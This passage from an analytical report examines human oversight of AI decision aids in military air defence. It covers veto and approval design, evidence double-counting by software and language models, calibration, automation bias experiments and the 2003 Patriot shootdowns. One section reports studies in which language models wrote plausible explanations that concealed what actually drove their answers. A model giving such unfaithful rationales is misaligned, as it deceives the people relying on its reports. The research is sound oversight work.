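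A veto suits cases where delay would do more harm than a mistaken action that people can reverse, but it depends on somebody watching and being ready to use it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires in its design standard that users have an active role at every level of automation, because their awareness of what a system is doing "cannot be sustained passively". It warns that less involvement may slow their responses in an emergency, which is when a supervisor would need the veto. A veto window therefore has to be long enough for someone to work out what is going on and then press a button.

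Sampling is for small, frequent decisions that nobody could approve one by one. Suppose the tool makes 1,000 merges in a month and 20 of them are wrong. An officer who re-examines 50 at random will, on average, find one wrong merge and miss 19. She would have to examine about 140 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Sampling can show that a tool is getting worse, but it does little to protect any particular aircraft.

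Limits would suit the merging step in the example. The air force could let the tool merge two reports by itself only if both contain a distance. The coastal receiver gives only a direction, so the tool would show two tracks and mark them as a possible match. This rule would have prevented the error without requiring anyone to approve hundreds of routine merges. It would also clutter the screen on busy days, so someone has to decide how much clutter is acceptable.

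Limits can also apply to the whole job. Maj. Gen. Luke Cropsey, who was in charge of the US Air Force's battle management programs, said at the conference covered by Air & Space Forces Magazine that operators can second-guess software with a narrow use because they still have a good idea of what the results should look like. His argument favours giving a new tool one well-understood task before connecting it to others. Operators become less able to second-guess the software as tasks are connected, because they may have good intuitions about each task but not about the combined result.

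### The quarrel over "the loop"

In *The End of the Loop*, US Army lawyer DiNapoli (2026) argues that the Pentagon should stop using the vocabulary of loops to evaluate AI, partly because whether a person is in or on the loop depends on where one draws it. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process includes steering, but only on the loop if it covers just speed and distance, even though the car behaves the same way in both cases. Uncrewed aircraft that fly alongside a crewed fighter raise the same problem. The pilot tells them what to do, and people disagree about whether giving that first order puts the pilot on the loop or out of it.

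The term also sets no standard for what the human does. DiNapoli lists nine roles that a human in the loop may play, taken from the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price. One is to correct errors, and another is to be a "warm body" whose presence preserves a human job. An air force could truthfully report having a human in the loop in either case.

His most concrete example is the collision of the US destroyer John S. McCain with a tanker in the Singapore Strait on 21 August 2017, which killed ten sailors. The Navy's investigation blamed mistakes by the crew. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made those mistakes more likely. The ship was in a backup manual mode, which allowed other stations to take over the steering unilaterally. Control passed to another station by accident, and for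 some crucial minutes the many humans in the loop on the bridge did not know which station was steering.

Bode objects more fundamentally that agency, the capacity to decide and act, is distributed between people and several networked systems and arises from their interaction. On this view it is a mistake to divide tasks according to what humans and machines each do best, a principle she finds in a 2018 concept note from the UK Ministry of Defence. Dividing tasks this way assumes that the strengths on each side are fixed. Handing a task to a machine also creates new weaknesses, such as lapses of attention in the people left to watch it. Bode cites the 2000 model in connection with this principle, which is a little unfair because Parasuraman and colleagues themselves stress that automation changes what people do and does not simply replace them.

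Despite these criticisms, the phrase "a human is in the loop" can be useful if it is accompanied by details of which human makes which decision, and with what information. An inspector can check the claim that "the battle manager approves the launch after seeing both reports", or that "nobody approves the merge; the software applies a rule that the air defence commander accepted in March". Once an air force has named the decision points, how anyone defines the loop matters little.

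DiNapoli's proposal comes close to this. He wants the Pentagon to require meaningful human control over AI in targeting, spread across design and testing, operation, and oversight. Less human involvement in one phase calls for more in another. He says operation and oversight correspond roughly to a human in the loop and a human on the loop, so his main addition is control during design and testing. He considers control generally meaningful if a human can understand and shape the system's outcomes. He defends this loose definition by comparing it to the "reasonable person" of civil law, which courts have long applied to new technologies. But courts have years to settle what is reasonable, and a battle manager who needs to know during an operation whether she has enough control gets more help from a list of decisions with times beside them.

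Naming the decisions only partly answers Bode. The list can make the manager responsible for the launch, but the label "possibly military" still influences her. Recording which earlier decisions each decision relies on would help. The list also includes only what someone has recognised as a choice. Merging on direction alone may be a default that a programmer set years ago and nobody has discussed since. The practical way to find such settings is to take a past case and ask at each step what would have made the screen look different.

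### The case for less supervision in air defence

Commanders argue hardest for taking people out of individual decisions in air defence. In February 2020 Gen. Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of the US-Canadian air defence command NORAD, told a Senate committee that the military had to move from "human in the loop" to "human on the loop". He said some existing systems were so manual that the human *was* the loop. He argued that machines should do what they can do, and that people should keep the decisions they have to make for ethical and moral reasons.

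Simple arithmetic supports him for some threats. A missile that travels at 900 metres a second and appears on radar 36 kilometres away arrives in 40 seconds. If twenty come at once and one operator has to approve each shot, she has two seconds for each. The US Army already works under this kind of pressure with C-RAM, a gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. DiNapoli quotes a former operator who said that such limited involvement "starts to reach the limits of what humans can react to". In the same article, DiNapoli argues that people can still control such a weapon in its fully automatic mode, because engineers analysed the data and programmed what counts as a threat. The ICRC, which he also cites, is not sure that control during development and deployment can make up for having little or no control when the weapon selects and attacks a target.

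That doubt seems justified. Engineers can specify in advance what a mortar round looks like, but they can't foresee every airliner with a broken transponder. Three of the four earlier definitions of meaningful control that DiNapoli compares require the ability to intervene. He leaves this requirement out, partly because states already use defensive weapons that would not meet it. Their practice shows that the requirement is inconvenient, but it doesn't show that people control these weapons without it.

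Supervision of a very fast system also has a built-in limit. Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz, researchers whom DiNapoli quotes, point out that controllers may be unable to stop a wrong engagement but can shut the system down afterwards to prevent another. That may be tolerable when the target is a suspected mortar round, since the first mistake usually wastes ammunition, but even one mistaken engagement of an airliner is unacceptable.

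The unidentified aircraft in the example is twelve minutes away, so the calculation for incoming missiles doesn't apply to it. The urgency of a missile attack doesn't justify automatic launches against slow, single aircraft. Much of the speed is also available while still requiring human approval. If the software in the US experiment had produced only workable plans, it would have saved 15 minutes and 50 seconds on each one. Commanders could have spent part of that time on checking, but they might have used it to attack more targets instead.

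Some argue that an opponent who automates fully will win. DiNapoli answers that the same logic would count against every rule of war. That is true, but it does not help a crew whose defences are too slow. The sensible response is to allow automatic fire against threats that leave no time for approval, within narrow limits on speed, size, direction and place, and to require approval for everything else.

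### Writing the allocation down

A written allocation has to list each decision, its owner, the information and minimum time the owner needs, and what happens if nobody answers. The owner should be a specific post that somebody fills on every shift. "The operator" is too vague if three people share the console.

The time allowed for all the decisions must fit within the time available. In the example, the aircraft will cross the boundary in a little over twelve minutes. Suppose the alert crews need five minutes to take off and four more to get alongside. To identify the aircraft before it crosses, they must receive the launch order within about three minutes of the first radar contact. Allowing half a minute to decide whether the two reports belong together, a minute to call air traffic control and a minute for the launch decision takes up two and a half minutes. If the manager doesn't respond,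 the request must reach her deputy within seconds, or the deputy's one-minute decision will come too late.

| Decision | Owner | Information needed | Minimum time | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which radar returns and signals the tool may discard | Air defence commander, with engineers' advice | Test results; examples of discarded reports | Several days, before use | The tool discards nothing |
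| Whether two reports come from one object, when one of them lacks a distance | Identification officer on duty | Both reports, their times, other objects in the same direction | 30 seconds | The reports stay separate |
| Whether to send the fighters | Battle manager | Both reports; air traffic control's answer; state of the alert fighters | 60 seconds | No launch; the request goes to her deputy after 15 seconds without a response |
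| Whether to call the fighters back | Battle manager; the crew can always break off for safety | Latest track; crew's report | 30 seconds | The crew continues, for identification only |
| Whether to declare the aircraft hostile | Regional air commander | Crew's description; radio attempts; air traffic control's answer | 2 minutes | The aircraft remains unidentified |
| Whether to permit fire | Minister or senior officer with that authority | All of the above; likely harm in the air and on the ground | 2 minutes | No permission; self-defence rules still apply |

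The figures are invented, and a real unit would have to time its own officers. The last column deserves the most debate because it determines what the system does when the link is down or everyone is busy. If nobody answers a launch request, an unidentified aircraft may enter defended airspace unescorted. The air force may decide that this is worse than a wasted flight and let the tool launch by itself once the deputy has also failed to respond. That would turn an approval into a veto in this one situation, and a commander should sign that decision beforehand.

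The allocation also has to specify what happens when less than the minimum time remains. If the radar first picks up the aircraft forty seconds before the launch deadline, a rushed approval would look the same in the log as a considered one. The unit could let the manager launch early and identify the aircraft inside the boundary, or it could keep fighters in the air on days when it expects short warnings. A software update or a change of mode should not move a decision from one owner to another unless the new owner accepts it. On the McCain, steering control moved to another station without the crew realizing it.

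The tool has to show the information listed in the information column. The battle manager is supposed to weigh both reports before she sends the fighters, and she can't do that if her screen shows a single track labelled "possibly military".

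## Showing the operator what a recommendation rests on

Adding a number to that label would improve it only slightly. Suppose the battle manager's screen now reads "possibly military, 64% hostile", where "hostile" means that the people flying the aircraft intend harm, whatever anyone later declares the aircraft to be. Nothing on the screen helps her judge whether the score is right or double what the evidence supports.

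### One source or two

In this example, which uses invented figures, an aircraft is flying straight towards the boundary with no transponder reply. Past experience suggests that one in ten such aircraft is hostile. The coastal receiver then reports a military type of radar. It does so for 80% of hostile aircraft and 20% of the others, so the report is four times as likely if the aircraft is hostile. A minute later, a neighbouring control centre sends a data-link message reporting a "probable military aircraft" at the same position. Such messages are also four times as likely for a hostile aircraft.

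The neighbouring centre may have its own evidence, such as a sighting by a patrol boat's crew. The two reports are then independent, meaning that for an aircraft of a given identity, an error in one does not make an error in the other more likely. But the centre may only have passed on the coastal receiver's detection, in which case its message adds no new evidence. The table covers 1,000 aircraft like this one.

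| Reports so far | Hostile aircraft that fit | Other aircraft that fit | Chance of hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Receiver's report | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| Receiver's report and an independent message | 64 | 36 | 64% |
| Receiver's report and a message that repeats it | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| Receiver's report and a message that is as likely as not a repeat | 72 | 108 | 40% |

Odds give the same results faster. The starting odds are 1 to 9. One report multiplies them by four, giving 4 to 9, which is a probability of 4 in 13, or 31%. A second independent report multiplies them by four again, giving 16 to 9, which is 16 in 25, or 64%.

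This assumes the reports concern the aircraft on the screen. If the radar signal came from another aircraft further out and the neighbouring centre repeated the mistake, the chance is still 10%. The same two messages can therefore justify a chance of 10%, 31% or 64%, depending on facts that the score leaves out.

Reports can also be partly dependent. If the neighbouring centre has its own receiver, it has made a separate observation, but a harmless military aircraft with its radar on would mislead both receivers in the same way. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated how much such overlap reduces the value of agreeing reports in artificial cases where each report is right 65% of the time. Three agreeing reports from one source count as three if their errors are independent. At a correlation of 0.3, they are worth only 1.7 independent reports,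 and at 0.6 about 1.3.

### Taking the overlap out

A program can correct for overlap if it has information on what the reports have in common. Suppose the two centres exchange only their conclusions, and each conclusion is 31%, or odds of 4/9. The program multiplies the two odds and divides by the odds based on the information the centres share. If they share only the starting odds, the result is 4/9 × 4/9 ÷ 1/9 = 16/9, or 64%. If they also share the receiver's report, the program divides by 4/9 instead, and the result is 4/9, or 31%.

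It is hard to know what to divide by. *Event-Triggered Distributed Target Tracking via PRIMEX* (2026) calls this impractical in sensor networks with limited bandwidth, because each node would have to recognise information that had already reached it by another route. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lists other ways data streams can overlap, such as by using the same map. Engineers can use conservative methods that never assume independence, but the results are somewhat less precise. The crudest equivalent here is to count only one of the two reports. That prevents a false 64%, but the operator also sees 31% when the patrol boat's crew really did see the aircraft.

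NATO has long had a standard for this kind of calculation. Stroscher and Schneider's *Comprehensive Approach to Improve Identification Capabilities* described a prototype in a German air control centre in 2000 that followed a draft of the standard. The prototype expressed each source's output as a set of likelihoods, multiplied them assuming the sources were independent, and applied the starting probabilities once, at the end. The centres exchanged what each source detected and interpreted it later, which made double-counting the starting probabilities less likely. *STANAG 4162* (2009), an edition of the standard that has since been replaced, has a chapter on "fusion options regarding dependencies", so its drafters knew that sources are not always independent.

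The prototype then uses the probabilities to recommend the decision with the lowest expected loss. Staff enter the losses in a table in advance, scoring how bad each decision would be for each possible identity of the aircraft. Suppose staying on the ground when the aircraft is hostile has a loss of 10, and launching needlessly has a loss of 1. At a 10% chance of hostile, staying on the ground has an expected loss of 1.0 and launching 0.9, so the program recommends a launch. It also recommends a launch at 31% and 64%, by wider margins.

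The recommendation is therefore the same whether or not the tool has double-counted, although double-counting would still give the crews and their commanders the wrong figure. The recommendation does depend on the table of losses. If staff had entered 8 points instead of 10, the program would have kept the fighters on the ground at 10%. An officer who sees only "launch" cannot know how close the decision was or whose valuation determined it.

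### When a language model combines the reports

Anyone who reads a one-page report from Maven's language models depends on how well they handled overlapping evidence.

Some current models do this well under ideal conditions. Shao and colleagues gave several models 2,976 artificial cases, each with two sources and three reports per source, and told them exactly how reliable and how closely related the reports were. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave the correct probability almost every time. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 gave agreeing reports too much weight. When three reports from one source were fully dependent, and so worth only one, Haiku counted them as nearly three, and two older open-weight models counted them as more than three. GPT-6 Luna gave reports too little weight and stayed too close to the starting probability.

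The obvious remedy is to instruct the model to count each source only once. This instruction helped Haiku when reports were fully dependent but harmed it when they were independent. Opus and Sol had been right without the instruction, but with it their answers were off by about 21 percentage points (root mean square) in the cases with independent errors. An air force that switches models, as the Pentagon did in 2026, would have to retest such an instruction after each switch.

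A control centre rarely knows the exact correlation between two reports. When Shao and colleagues replaced some of the exact figures with a verbal description of the dependence, Opus matched the full-information answer in only 319 of 998 cases and Sol in 435. Some mismatches were to be expected without the figures, but the drop shows how much the good results depended on information that an operational system may not have.

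In a less tidy test using news articles, *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) found that two small models, Llama 3.2 and phi4, counted reports and ignored a note that the reports shared a source. A table of where each report came from worked better than an instruction for Llama 3.2 and Gemini Flash, though phi4 ignored both. Removing copies before the model sees them is more dependable, but it also led Llama 3.2 to accept fewer true claims, because repetition had been persuading it of those too. A detector that compared wording never recognised an article as a copy once a language model had rewritten it. The same problem could affect intelligence reporting, where each headquarters may summarise a message in its own words before passing it on.

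Asking several models for a second opinion does not solve the problem. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that three agents that share a model family, a document collection or a tool may supply much less independent information than three separate sources would. It also found that a model gives a statement different weight depending on its claimed source, even when nothing authenticates the claim. If the data link message began "confirmed by intelligence", those words alone could shift the assessment.

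### What belongs on the screen

The score has to come with its sources, the age of each observation and any known or suspected dependence between the sources. These details are part of the data's provenance, the record of its origin, its date and every change made to it. The display for the unidentified aircraft might look like this.

| Evidence | Source | Age | Dependence | Effect on the score |
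|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position, course, no transponder reply | Ground radar | 4 seconds | None known | Starting chance of 10% |
| Signal from a military type of radar | Coastal receiver, direction only | 70 seconds | May come from another aircraft | 10% to 31% |
| "Probable military aircraft" | Neighbouring control centre | Message 10 seconds; observation unknown | May repeat the coastal receiver | None, or up to 64% |
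| Civil flight plans | Not checked | – | – | Could lower the score |

Age needs its own column because a message can be newer than the observation it reports. The aircraft covers almost 14 kilometres a minute, so it has flown more than 40 kilometres since a position recorded three minutes ago, even if the message has only just arrived. Reference data can also be out of date. The receiver's software identifies a radar by comparing its signal with a stored library, and an old library may not show that a civil operator has since bought the same equipment. Outdated reference data may also explain the strike on the school in Minab.

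The row for flight plans is there because without it the operator couldn't tell whether evidence was missing or reassuring. Farrell (2022), in *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification*, argues that automated identification has to convey uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance to the user. A score of 50% can result from strong evidence on both sides or from almost no evidence. Somebody should find out which source is wrong if the evidence conflicts, or gather more if there is little.

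In *Ethical Human-AI Agent Interface Considerations*, Couch and Miller (2025) of the US Air Force Institute of Technology propose a pilot display that separates these cases. For each sensor, it shows the belief that an aircraft belongs to a class, the disbelief, and the remaining ignorance. In their example, the overall reading is "enemy", but one of the sensors also supports "neutral". The pilot can then decide which sensors to rely on or look for more information. Their slides include no results from pilots who used the display.

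Stroscher and Schneider say that their prototype in 2000 reliably identified cases where sources pointed to different allegiances, and could bring them to the operator's attention "if desired". Making the warning optional was unwise, because a single score misleads most in those cases. But an operator who gets a warning for every minor disagreement will learn to dismiss them, so a sensible threshold is whether the disagreement could change a decision. The possible repeat in the data link message would not affect the launch, but it should appear in the crews' briefing and again before anyone considers declaring the aircraft hostile.

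### Whether 64% means 64%

A confidence score can be wrong even when the tool lists all its sources. A tool is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its results, so that 80% of the outputs it gives 80% confidence are right. To measure calibration, analysts take past tracks whose identity they later established, group them by score and count how many the tool got right in each group. If the tool gave each of 200 aircraft a 64% probability of being hostile and only about 62 were, it is seriously overconfident, and double counting is a likely cause. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* recommends a similar check for sensor fusion in general, in which engineers compare the actual errors with those the software predicts. A lasting difference suggests an overlooked correlation, a timing error or a bad model of the noise.

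Fifty known outcomes are enough to distinguish 64% from 31%, but distinguishing 80% from 75% takes several hundred. Air forces rarely have that many. Many tracks fly out of range before anyone identifies them, and fighters mostly inspect the ones that looked suspicious, so the known outcomes are not a fair sample.

Calibration can also fail when circumstances change. Suppose engineers tuned the tool during an exercise in which one aircraft in ten was hostile, and the air force then uses it in peacetime, when the figure is one in a hundred. Two independent reports that an aircraft is hostile now justify only a 14% probability, but the tool still shows 64%. Only the starting probability is out of date; the sensors work as well as before and the arithmetic is the same. Someone has to be responsible for updating the starting probability, and the screen should show it.

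A tool can be well calibrated but still useless. If one in ten aircraft were hostile and the tool gave every aircraft a 10% chance of being hostile, it would be perfectly calibrated but would not help the battle manager distinguish hostile aircraft from the rest. Accuracy and calibration therefore need separate tests. *Beyond Accuracy* (Dietzsch and Shiguemori, 2026) used suspicious air traffic to compare AI models that handle both images and text. The AI reached 96% accuracy, against 75% for the baseline. But the most accurate model was systematically overconfident, while the second showed "useful doubt" by expressing uncertainty in ambiguous cases. The paper concludes that the second kind suits work in which a human decides. That is probably right for the battle manager, who can phone air traffic control about a case the tool marks as doubtful but has no reason to call about a confident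 mistake.

### What an explanation can show

A score and its sources don't show how the software used the sources to reach the score. For image recognition, engineers often use a heatmap, which colours the parts of a picture that raised or lowered the score for a class. One method of making a heatmap is to repeatedly hide random parts of the picture and record how the score changes.

HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB's *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) works through an example for a submarine crew. A classifier scores a whaling ship 28% as a "training ship", which counts as civilian, and 20% as a "patrol boat", which counts as military. The proposed display warns the officer that the two scores are close. A heatmap then shows that the military score came mainly from an object on the bow. The officer zooms in, recognises a harpoon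 and concludes that the ship is civilian.

The heatmap was useful because it directed the officer's attention to something he could judge for himself. It did not establish that the object was a harpoon, and an officer who had never seen one might have taken it for a gun and trusted the military label more. The example also comes from a photograph the team selected, shown on a mock-up of a screen, and HENSOLDT makes military sensors. The paper acknowledges that explanation methods work "only to a certain level", and that systems with several layers need explanations of each layer and of how the layers combine. In the battle manager's case, even a perfectly accurate heatmap of the receiver's signal might not reveal that the tool had attached the signal to the wrong aircraft.

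A language model can explain its answer in plain English. The explanation is easier to follow than a heatmap, but more dangerous to rely on, because it is further output from the same model and may not describe what produced the answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples of multiple-choice questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A on new questions and wrote plausible arguments for it that did not mention the pattern. In another test, the prompt suggested a wrong answer, and one model's accuracy fell by about 36 percentage points.

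Later models that reason at length before answering had the same fault. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints to questions and measured how often models acknowledged a hint that had changed their answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in about 25% of cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Both models are now old, and the rates for those in Maven could be higher or lower. But a buyer should not assume that a model's written rationale is accurate without testing that model.

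If the battle manager's tool used such a model, it might write that the aircraft's course and speed suggest a military flight when the receiver's report had actually determined the score. Running the assessment again with one piece of evidence removed is a more reliable way to find out what the score depends on. If the score drops from 64% to 10% when the coastal receiver and every message derived from it are left out, the whole rise depended on that receiver. This test doesn't rely on the model's own explanation, but the software needs a record of which messages derive from which source. The test also shows only what the score depends on, and a score can be wrong even when it depends on the right evidence.

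An air force can avoid the problem for the identity score by calculating it with explicit arithmetic, as the NATO method does. The multiplication is then the actual reason for the score, and anyone can check it. A language model could still find documents and draft the summary, but it would not produce the score.

### Answers with page numbers

Language models are more obviously suited to looking things up in manuals, where they can give a reference for each answer. Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) built such a system for the Brazilian Air Force and ran a pilot study with four of its image analysts. The analysts identify radars, antennas and command posts in reconnaissance pictures by comparing them with descriptions in a technical manual. Because the work is secret, the system runs offline.

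Software first cuts the manuals into overlapping passages and stores each with its document title and page number. It also reads the text inside diagrams, and a small vision model writes a caption for each diagram. When an analyst asks a question, the system retrieves the 20 passages closest to it in meaning. A second model ranks these passages more carefully and keeps at most five. A language model then writes an answer from them and cites its sources.

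A page number makes an answer quick to check, but someone still has to open the page, because a language model can cite a real page that does not support its claim. In this system, the model may also rely on a caption that another model wrote, which may misdescribe the diagram on the page. The software removes duplicate passages only if their text is identical, so a rule that two manuals word slightly differently could still look like two separate sources. Dantas and colleagues plan to add automatic checks that answers match the retrieved text, but have not yet reported how often the citations are right.

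In the test, each analyst answered ten multiple-choice questions on electromagnetic waves and antennas and could consult the manual. Three language models running on a laptop answered the same questions, first with a justification of two to four lines and then with only the letter of the answer.

| Who answered | Score out of 10 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst 1 | 10 | 26 |
| Analyst 2 | 10 | 42 |
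| Analyst 3 | 10 | 23 |
| Analyst 4 | 8 | 15 |
| Qwen 2.5 (14 billion parameters), letter only | 8 | 7.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, with justification | 8 | 20.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (14 billion), letter only | 8 | 23.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1, with justification | 8 | 38.0 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion), letter only | 7 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1, with justification | 5 | 7.4 |

The system scored 8 out of 10, matching the lowest of the four human scores, which averaged 9.5. It took 20.3 minutes with justifications, which the researchers call essential for auditing. That is faster than the human average of 26.5 minutes but slower than the analyst who also scored 8. The study's summary describes 8 as the human score and gives the system's time as 7.1 minutes, which is its time without justifications.

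Llama's score fell from 7 to 5 when it had to justify its answers, but this is weak evidence that justifying them made it less accurate. Dantas and colleagues suggest that a small model which makes an early mistake in its justification then picks an answer to fit it. That is plausible, since these models choose each word based on the ones before it. But the researchers also changed the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into the choice of words, using 0.3 for answers with justifications and zero for those without. Either change, or chance, could explain a difference of two questions. The two larger models scored 8 with and without justifications.

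Ten questions are too few to make any of these scores precise. A system that gets 8 out of 10 might have a true success rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%. The scores also do not show how much the retrieved pages helped, because the questions covered basic physics, which a general model may have learned in training, and no model was tested without the manual for comparison.

The analysts also wrote a reconnaissance report on one picture by hand, then rated the task's mental demand at 6.0 out of 7, effort at 5.0 and overall load at 4.2. These ratings suggest that the task is demanding enough for help to be welcome. Whether this system would help is still unknown, because no analyst has used it in a test. Dantas and colleagues plan to have the same four people repeat the task with it. If the picture is the same, practice alone could make the second attempt feel easier.

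The pilot supports the fairly modest conclusion that an air force can use an ordinary laptop without a network connection to run a system that answers questions about its doctrine. On ten basic questions, the best configurations did as well as the weakest of four trained analysts. When it also had to justify its answers, the main model needed about two minutes per question on that laptop. The battle manager has one minute to decide on the launch, so a tool like this would need faster hardware or would have to prepare its reasons before she asked for them.

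## Checking a recommendation in the time available

A battle manager can properly check a recommendation in a minute if she knows in advance what to look at and her screen can display it. Otherwise she can only judge whether the recommendation sounds reasonable, which doesn't catch most wrong ones because they sound reasonable too.

### Four steps

The operator first forms her own view, before she sees the tool's. The screen could show her the radar contact and the receiver's signal but hold back the label and the recommendation for ten seconds while she taps "airliner", "military" or "can't tell". If the tool then gives a different answer, she has a reason to look again. She would tend to read the reports as support for "possibly military" if she saw that label first.

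Next she checks the source data to see whether the receiver measured a distance, how old its observation is, and whether the neighbouring centre detected anything itself or only passed on a message.

Then she looks for evidence against the recommendation. The track already provides some, because an altitude of 9,000 metres and a speed of 830 kilometres an hour are normal for an airliner in cruise. An attacker might fly that way on purpose, so this does not prove the aircraft is an airliner, but it is a good reason to have a colleague phone air traffic control while she works.

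Finally, she accepts the recommendation, changes it, rejects it or asks for more information. A screen with only "accept" and "reject" buttons doesn't let her change the recommendation, which is the right choice here. She can launch the fighters and tell the crews that the aircraft may be an airliner with a failed transponder, which corrects the tool's mistake without delay.

### Why people skip the steps

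Researchers divide the errors caused by automation bias into two kinds. Errors of commission include briefing crews to expect a military aircraft that is not there, and errors of omission include failing to act because the tool raised no alert. The four steps help only with errors of commission, because when the tool discards a radar return, the user has no recommendation to check.

A reliable tool can make its users less careful. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more errors from over-reliance when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. People also tend to miss things they rarely see. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe and colleagues gave volunteers a task modelled on baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the target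 objects when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did. If an air force makes its tool more accurate, reviewers may therefore catch a smaller share of the remaining errors.

Constant approvals also wear people down. The Military Times opinion piece *The military's fabled 'human in the loop' for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) describes a medical machine that kept stopping with poorly explained error messages. Its operators got used to pressing P to proceed, dozens or hundreds of times a day. During a real malfunction, one operator restarted the machine several times and unknowingly gave repeated overdoses.

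The best-known military allegation concerns Lavender, a system Israel has used to search databases of suspected combatants. Just Security cites reporting that operators often treated its recommendations as if they were human decisions. Kahn and her co-authors think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably incorrect, and that the tool's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted. Because the facts are disputed, controlled experiments are a better guide to how people behave.

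### What the experiments measured

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. Participants did five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, then ten real rounds with 10 or 7 seconds each. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then suggested an identification, and participants could change their answer to match. Horowitz and Kahn randomized whether the advice was right and whether participants were told that the adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still in testing.

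Participants switched their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated switching rate was 20% among people with the least background in AI, 25% among those with some, and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it.

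The evidence is too thin to conclude that a short introductory course on AI is worse than none. Three quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31 on a background scale that runs to 1, so the figure of 16% rests on few people. Switching is also not an error in itself. Participants averaged 2.65 correct out of five practice rounds, barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice.

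In their 2026 study, Kahn and colleagues separated right advice from wrong. They compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, who did the same task in May 2025, with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could check the picture against a guide, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of trials and the survey group did so in 9.0%. Both percentages are of all trials in those rounds, including those with right advice. Among trials with wrong advice only, the estimates are 8.3% and 18.2% after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

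Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the difference, but they say they cannot prove it. The cadets were better at the task from the start, with 77% right in practice against 52%. The adjustment accounts for practice scores, but not for everything else that distinguishes people who choose a military academy. The two surveys were also three years apart, and cadets in a classroom exercise had much less at stake than an officer on duty.

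The cadets switched in 8.5% of rounds when told that the adviser was well tested, and in 4.6% when told that it was still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference. Kahn and colleagues credit the cadets for this. But in the experiment, the adviser described as well tested was wrong as often as the one described as still in testing. An officer who trusts a tool because of its test record depends on whoever described that record to her.

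Both experiments also had participants commit to an answer before they saw the advice, which is the first of the four steps. A battle manager who sees the recommendation first lacks that protection, so she may be easier to mislead than the participants were. Neither experiment measured errors of omission.

In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Cummings, Boussemart and colleagues (2010) expected people to rely more on automation when short of time. Participants planning Tomahawk cruise missile strikes did use the automation significantly more often under time pressure, but their way of solving the problem showed no statistically significant change. Planners can therefore use a tool more without relying on it to do their reasoning. Earlier tests of an aid for redirecting Tomahawks in flight, however, revealed a potential for automation bias, and more automation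 did not necessarily improve the controllers' performance.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air and missile defence system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people. Patriot needs an operator's authorisation to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on his experience as an Army psychologist who had worked on the Patriot system since the late 1970s. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance was not to use automatic mode. The guidance changed in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraqi ballistic missiles arrived too fast for a person to take part in each step. The Army was pleased with the results and kept relying on automatic mode after the war. Hawley urged caution in 1992, by his own account without success.

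Such trust was risky over Iraq in 2003 because coalition sorties far outnumbered Iraqi missiles. SpaceNews, citing a Defense Science Board inquiry, reports that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while Iraq launched nine ballistic missiles. If the software had misidentified one sortie in a thousand as a missile, crews would have seen about 41 false missiles and nine real ones.

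According to the inquiry, which MIT Technology Review quotes, operators "were trained to trust the system's software". The equipment for identifying friend or foe performed very poorly, and the batteries had little or no contact with the radar planes tracking friendly aircraft. Even a sceptical operator therefore had little to check the software against. The public has only a summary of the inquiry, because the Defense Science Board classified the full report.

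After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a "second look" before Patriot fired, so crews kept their launchers on standby. Then radar interference produced a false missile track. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, and Hawley says the officer only meant to prepare. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired and destroyed the F-18. The safeguard required a human action, but the person who took it either did not know or did not remember that it would trigger a launch.

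Accounts differ on how much the crews decided. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) say that in some of the incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed an engagement on a wrongly identified track. In other work, Cummings describes operators who had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. Confirming a wrong track is an error of commission, but an operator who fails to veto within ten seconds may just have run out of time. Hawley writes that both crews did what the Army had trained them to do.

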